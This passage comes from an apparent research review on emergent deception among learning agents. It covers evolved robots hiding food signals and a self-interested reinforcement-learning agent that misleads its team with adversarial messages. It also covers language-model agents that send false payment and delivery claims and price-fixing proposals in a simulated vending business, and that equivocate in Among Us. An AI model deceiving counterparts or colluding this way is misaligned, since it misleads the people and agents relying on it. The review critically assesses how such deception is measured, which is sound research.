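Compared with a random signal, M1 raises the female's payoff by 2.7 and lowers the male's by 0.7. Replacing M1 with M2 changes neither payoff, so M2 has the same effects relative to a random signal, even though it informs the male rather than misleading him. A replacement test therefore measures how a signal affects each agent's payoff, but not whether it misleads.

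This requires knowing how the signal changes an estimate of the state. Bayes' rule gives the estimate for a receiver that has learned the sender's rule. If the receiver is still in training, the experimenter can try to recover the estimate by training a second network, or probe, to read the state from the receiver's internal activity. But a probe shows only that the information is present, so the replacement test is still necessary to show that the receiver acts on it.

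Finally, a signal can pass all these tests by accident. The retraining test described earlier helps establish whether reward is keeping the signal in use, and training records can show how it arose.

### Robots that go dark near food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred simulated robots that foraged in colonies of ten. Each arena contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every time step at the food and lost one for every time step at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, without losing points for doing so.

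A small neural network controlled each robot, with 30 connection strengths that were random at the start. After each generation, the best performers supplied the genes for the next, with some mutation and recombination. This is selection rather than reinforcement learning, but here too the blue light had no meaning at first. The robots' interests could conflict because only eight of the ten could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

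The experiment had four versions. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best colonies or the best individuals. Each version ran 20 times for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues also evolved colonies whose lights didn't work.

When the robots were identical and selection favoured whole colonies, two opposite conventions appeared. In 12 runs the robots lit up mainly near the food, and others approached the light. In the other eight they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those runs the others avoided the light. Colonies that signalled near food scored higher, averaging about 260 points against 197. But no run switched convention in the last 200 generations, since changing only the signalling or only the response would have disrupted the system.

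Floreano and colleagues describe a deceptive signalling strategy that appeared when the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals. In all 20 runs the robots tended to light up away from the food, but in 17 runs other robots still approached the light. Colonies with working lights also did worse than colonies without them.

The proposed explanation is that the light first became informative by accident. Early robots lit up at random, but as they learned to stay near the food, more light came from there. Robots that approached the light therefore found food sooner. Once robots were approaching light, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up elsewhere. In a separate experiment, robots that could only light up at random came to approach light, which supports the first part of the explanation, but the second part remains an inference.

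The measure of signalling that Floreano and colleagues used can't distinguish a robot that misleads its rivals from one that only withholds information. It is the share of time a robot was lit near the food minus the share of time it was lit near the poison. A robot that lures others away from the food gets a negative score, but so does one that goes dark when it feeds and lights up at random everywhere else.

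Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined this version of the experiment more closely. They measured how well the blue light indicated the direction of the food. At each step, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light and noted which one contained the food. If the food is in the quarter with rank q for a share p(q) of the time, the information is

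I = (log 4 − H) / log 4, where H = −Σ p(q) log p(q).

The index I is 0 if the food is equally often in each quarter and 1 if it is always in a quarter of the same brightness rank. It is 1 whether that quarter is the brightest or the darkest, so interpreting it also requires knowing how the robots respond to light.

When the robots could evolve their use of the light, the measure I rose to 0.12 by generation 16. It would have this value if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent. The robots then began to light up less, especially near the food, and the measure fell sharply. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food.

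The information never fell to zero, however, and the robots were still weakly attracted to light. A rough calculation shows why light still indicated food. In the late generations, robots near the food had their lights on about 12 per cent of the time. If the reported concentration of 0.83 is the share of robots at the food, then on average about 10 per cent of all robots were lit there, in 2.4 per cent of the arena. Even if every other robot had kept its light on, light would have been about 24 times as dense near the food as elsewhere.

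On average, then, the light made a robot's estimate of the food's position more accurate. The robots therefore had reason to keep responding, even though a light away from the food could send them the wrong way. Similarly, the fireflies' signal is worth following even though some senders exploit it.

Mitri and colleagues mostly describe the robots as concealing or suppressing information, and their evidence supports that description better than it supports deception. They measured selection against lighting up near the food. It tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to light, although the correlation was weak and significant in only 11 of 20 runs. This selection explains why robots went dark while feeding. They didn't measure what a robot gained by lighting up somewhere else. If decoy lights had been spreading, one might also expect the robots to be lit more and more often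 overall, but they weren't.

Some of the remaining signals were probably accidents of mutation. When Mitri and colleagues made mutations a hundred times rarer in the second half of a run, robots had their lights on near the food 8 per cent of the time rather than 12. As the light became less informative, selection against revealing the food weakened, so mutation could keep a variety of signals in the population.

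The colonies' lower performance doesn't measure receiver cost either. Every robot was both a sender and a receiver, so the average combines any gain from signalling with any loss from responding. A direct test would rerun the same trial with one robot's light switched off at the moment it misleads, then compare the two runs' scores for that robot and for the ones that had approached it.

### A self-interested agent on a team's channel

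In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok measured gains and losses much more directly. They trained a cooperative team, replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent. They then let the team learn again.

The agents moved on a grid and could see only their surroundings. They exchanged lists of numbers with nearby agents, which could pass the information on. In the coverage task, six agents earned rewards for visiting cells that no agent had visited. In split coverage, only cells in the right-hand part of the grid counted. In path planning, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without any two occupying the same cell, and each earned a reward for every step it spent at its goal.

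The table gives average rewards per agent. "Silent" means that the self-interested agent couldn't send messages to the team.

| Task | Agent | Original team | Silent | Sending messages | After the team relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team member | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team member | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
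| | Self-interested agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team member | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

In every task, the self-interested agent got more than twice as much reward when it could send messages, and the other agents got less. The path planning results are the least certain because the silent agent's reward varied widely between episodes.

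The size of the total loss depended on the task. In split coverage, the self-interested agent gained about 63 points from its messages and the other five agents together lost about 64, so the messages mainly moved reward from the team to the sender. In path planning, the sender gained about 20 points and the other 15 agents together lost nearly 290. Under a definition that requires a fall in total welfare, the messages would count as deceptive in path planning but barely in split coverage, although the agent learned the same way in both tasks.

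Comparing the messages with silence shows that they were valuable to the agent, but an honest agent's messages would have affected the team too. These figures don't include the comparison of old and new messages suggested earlier.

Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested whether the messages were false. They trained an interpreter on the cooperative agents' messages until it could reconstruct what each sender had seen. In an example from the coverage task, its precision was 0.82 for a cooperative agent and 0.29 for the self-interested one. The figures were 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning.

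It is reasonable to read the messages by the old code because the team still responded according to it. Otherwise, a poor reconstruction could mean that the sender was using a different code rather than giving false information. Blumenkamp and Prorok also examined what the receivers represented internally, and found that the receivers' estimates of which cells the team had covered became wrong when the self-interested agent could send messages. This is better evidence that the receivers were misled than the interpreter's score alone.

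The training method gave the sender an unusual advantage. It reinforced messages that earned a reward, but it could also calculate how a small change in each message would alter the other agents' choices by tracing the effect through their networks. A sender trained this way might find patterns of numbers that trigger a useful response without conveying anything false, just as signal 1 makes the programmed receiver flee. The faulty coverage estimates count against this explanation, but they come from the coverage tasks, so they don't rule it out for path planning.

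The self-interested agent's training ignored the other agents' rewards, but gave it no explicit goal of misleading anyone or harming the team. When Blumenkamp and Prorok placed it in a separate area, where it didn't compete with the team, its messages made no difference to performance. So the gain depended on competition rather than being a general effect of adding an agent to the channel, as one would expect if training had reinforced the messages for their effect on rivals.

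Once the team could learn again, its members recovered most of what they had lost, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had when silent. Its gain had therefore depended on receivers that didn't adapt. But this last stage trained the team against a self-interested agent that had stopped learning, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to later work. The result shows that a team can learn to resist a particular deceiver, but not that continued learning eliminates deception. A sender that also kept learning might have found new misleading messages, as the sender does in the cycles described in the previous section.

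### Language models that start with a shared vocabulary

Several studies from 2026 use language models as agents. The models' words have meanings before the game begins, so an experimenter can often compare a statement with the facts without first working out what the agents' signals mean. This makes false statements easier to find, but it doesn't show whether anyone believed them, or how much they helped the sender or harmed the receiver.

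*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, its bias b and the payoff rule, and sent a message. Eight models produced nearly 40,000 messages, with biases ranging from 0 to 0.12.

The models usually reported the true number plus their bias. With no bias, they reported the true number exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoffs made little difference.

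The receiver was a statistical decoder that Hasani Balyani and his co-authors fitted to the messages. Because the exaggeration was so regular, the decoder learned to subtract it. Suppose the state is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, so the sender's loss is lowest when the receiver chooses 0.62. The table shows each agent's loss for two reports and two receivers.

| Report | Receiver | Act | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
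|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Takes the number literally | 0.62 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| 0.62 | Subtracts the bias | 0.50 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Takes the number literally | 0.50 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Subtracts the bias | 0.38 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 |

The exaggerated report misleads a receiver that takes it literally. But with the fitted decoder, the sender does no better than an honest sender whom the receiver believes, and the receiver loses nothing. The report of 0.62 is false in content, but it is fully informative to that decoder.

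Even calling the message false requires an interpretation. In the main conditions, most messages were numbers. "0.62" might be a false statement about the state or a true statement about the act the sender wants. If the sender and receiver understood it in the second way, it would not be a lie.

The messages conveyed far more information than the equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model allows. At a bias of 0.12, they conveyed about 82 per cent of the information in full disclosure, compared with 18 per cent at the best equilibrium. Against a decoder fitted to the sender's actual messages, the sender does better by revealing everything than by giving a vague interval, so this result doesn't mean the models were trying to be honest against their own interest. Some models could state the correct equilibrium intervals when told how many there were, but doing so usually lowered their payoff.

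The study also shows how a probe can produce a wrong result. In one condition, the model GPT-5.5 correctly described the boundaries of seven intervals in 80 per cent of its messages. The planned decoder read only the first number in each message, so it mixed up interval labels with positions on the scale, and its output wrongly indicated that the model used only two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by reading the messages. Experimenters who rely on a fitted decoder to show that a trained agent misleads should check it in a similar way, although learned signals have no ordinary meaning to check against.

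### False claims in a simulated business

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied emails between language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses. Each simulation covered a year. The models set their own prices, bought stock and could trade with one another. Their instructions were to run a profitable business and contained nothing about deception or collusion.

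The main classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails as misaligned. The label also covers threats, manipulation and proposals to fix prices, so this figure isn't a rate of deception. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails, or roughly 8 per cent of all emails, contained false factual claims. Another 21 per cent or so of the misaligned emails concerned collusion. A proposal to fix prices may harm customers without misleading the firm that receives it.

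A program checked factual claims against the simulator's records, so the evidence that they were false is fairly direct. Whether the models meant to deceive is much less clear. The main classifier found no explicit intention to mislead in the reasoning behind any of 131 false-claim emails. Classifiers from two other model families found such an intention for 4 of 127 emails and 5 of 105. These are minimum figures, because the classifiers read summaries of the models' reasoning, which may leave out an intention to mislead.

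Many of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries. A model could check payments in its bank records, and for 73 per cent of the false payment claims, it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. No available tool could confirm a past delivery, so some false delivery claims might reflect poor record-keeping. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out intent.

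Reading the emails alone also missed some apparent deception. In 69 emails that the first two stages of classification had not marked as misaligned, the reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something.

The emails were more likely to be misaligned when the sender was short of stock, with odds about 1.6 times as high. A firm might lie to obtain supplies, but it might also make more mistakes under pressure. The estimate was lower with labels from the other classifiers, and no longer clearly different from no effect.

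Li and his co-authors count an email as misaligned whether or not its recipient believed it, its sender profited or anyone lost money. They report that the models earned less on average in competition ($1,447) than alone ($3,076), but don't attribute the difference to the messages. One could measure benefit and cost by restarting a simulation just before a false email, replacing the false claim with the true one and following both firms' profits over many repetitions.

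The models also didn't learn to make these claims through rewards in the vending game, so even if a false payment claim made a profit, the profit wouldn't explain why the model made the claim. A functional account would have to be based on the model's earlier training, or on later training that rewarded successful claims.

### Vague talk and winning

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with the language model Llama 3.2. Impostors try to eliminate the other players without being discovered. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject.

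Another language model, Gemini, classified the players' deceptive remarks. It labelled 91.2 per cent as equivocation (vague or evasive language), 2.2 per cent as falsification and 0.7 per cent as concealment. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. The study defines equivocal remarks as technically true, so checking statements against the facts would miss most of the remarks the study counts as deceptive.

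Equivocation is also hard to distinguish from saying little. An impostor who says "I was near Storage earlier" may reduce the others' suspicion, leave it unchanged or increase it. To find out which, researchers would have to measure each listener's suspicion of the speaker before and after the remark. The study recorded votes but didn't measure suspicion.

None of the three types of deception predicted which side won. Equivocation had an odds ratio of 1.00, which means no association. Falsification had an odds ratio of 0.82, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no association. This is evidence against a large overall benefit, though not against a benefit in particular situations. Impostors may be most evasive when they are already in danger of losing, so evasion could help them and still show no association with winning.

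Milkowski and Weninger find more equivocation in games with more ejections, and they interpret this as a response to social pressure. But ejections can happen only after meetings, and players speak only at meetings, so a game with more ejections gives players more opportunities to equivocate even if their way of speaking never changes.

Replaying the same meeting would be more informative. An experimenter could keep the game's history fixed, replace one evasive remark with a plain one and record the vote, repeating this many times to average out chance. The change in an impostor's survival rate would measure the remark's benefit, and the change in the other players' win rate would measure its cost.

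High deception rates in other games don't show that deception benefits the sender either. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports win rates and deception rates for language models competing in bids. In the single-round version, Qwen's deception rate was 0.88 when the instructions didn't mention deception and 0.94 when they allowed it. Its win rate rose from 0.08 to 0.12. DeepSeek's deception rate rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but its win rate stayed at 0.04. Permission to deceive may also change other parts of a bid, so even Qwen's small improvement needn't come from false statements.

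The map game in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to a complete test. Comparing the first agent's report with the true cell values shows which entries are false, and the second agent's choice shows how it responded. Rerunning the round with an accurate report would show the sender's gain and the receiver's loss. In the earlier maze experiment, the experimenters gave the buyer and seller an explicit model of a partner's beliefs. The map game's agents had no such model, so intention would need a separate test.

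### The cases against the conditions

The table lists the evidence for each condition. The last column concerns the error requirement.

| Case | Receiver misled | Sender benefit | Receiver cost | Not an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved robots, 2007 | Inferred from lights away from the food | Inferred from competition for food | Colony average fell, but no separate measure for receivers | Inferred from how the behaviour could have evolved |
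| Evolved robots, 2009 | Light remained informative on average; individual lights not tested | Measured for going dark near food, not for lighting up elsewhere | Not measured separately | Selection favoured concealment; mutation maintained some of the variation |
| Self-interested agent with a fixed team | Measured from messages and, in the coverage tasks, receivers' estimates | Measured against silence | Measured against silence | Supported by training and by the lack of effect without competition |
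| The same agent after the team relearned | Not clearly measured | None; it earned less than when silent | Small or none | The experiment didn't test new learning by the sender |
| Map game with language models | False reports measured; belief inferred from choices | Inferred from the cells the sender obtained | Inferred from the cells the receiver chose | Suggested by the pattern of false reports |
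| Biased advisers | Not misled if the receiver corrects for the bias | None with the fitted decoder | None with the fitted decoder | Exaggeration closely follows the bias, but its purpose is uncertain |
| Vending-machine businesses | False claims measured; recipients' beliefs not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Explicit intent in 0 of 131 false-claim emails, using incomplete reasoning records |
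| *Among Us* | Type of remark classified; listeners' beliefs not measured | No association with winning | Not measured separately | Not established |
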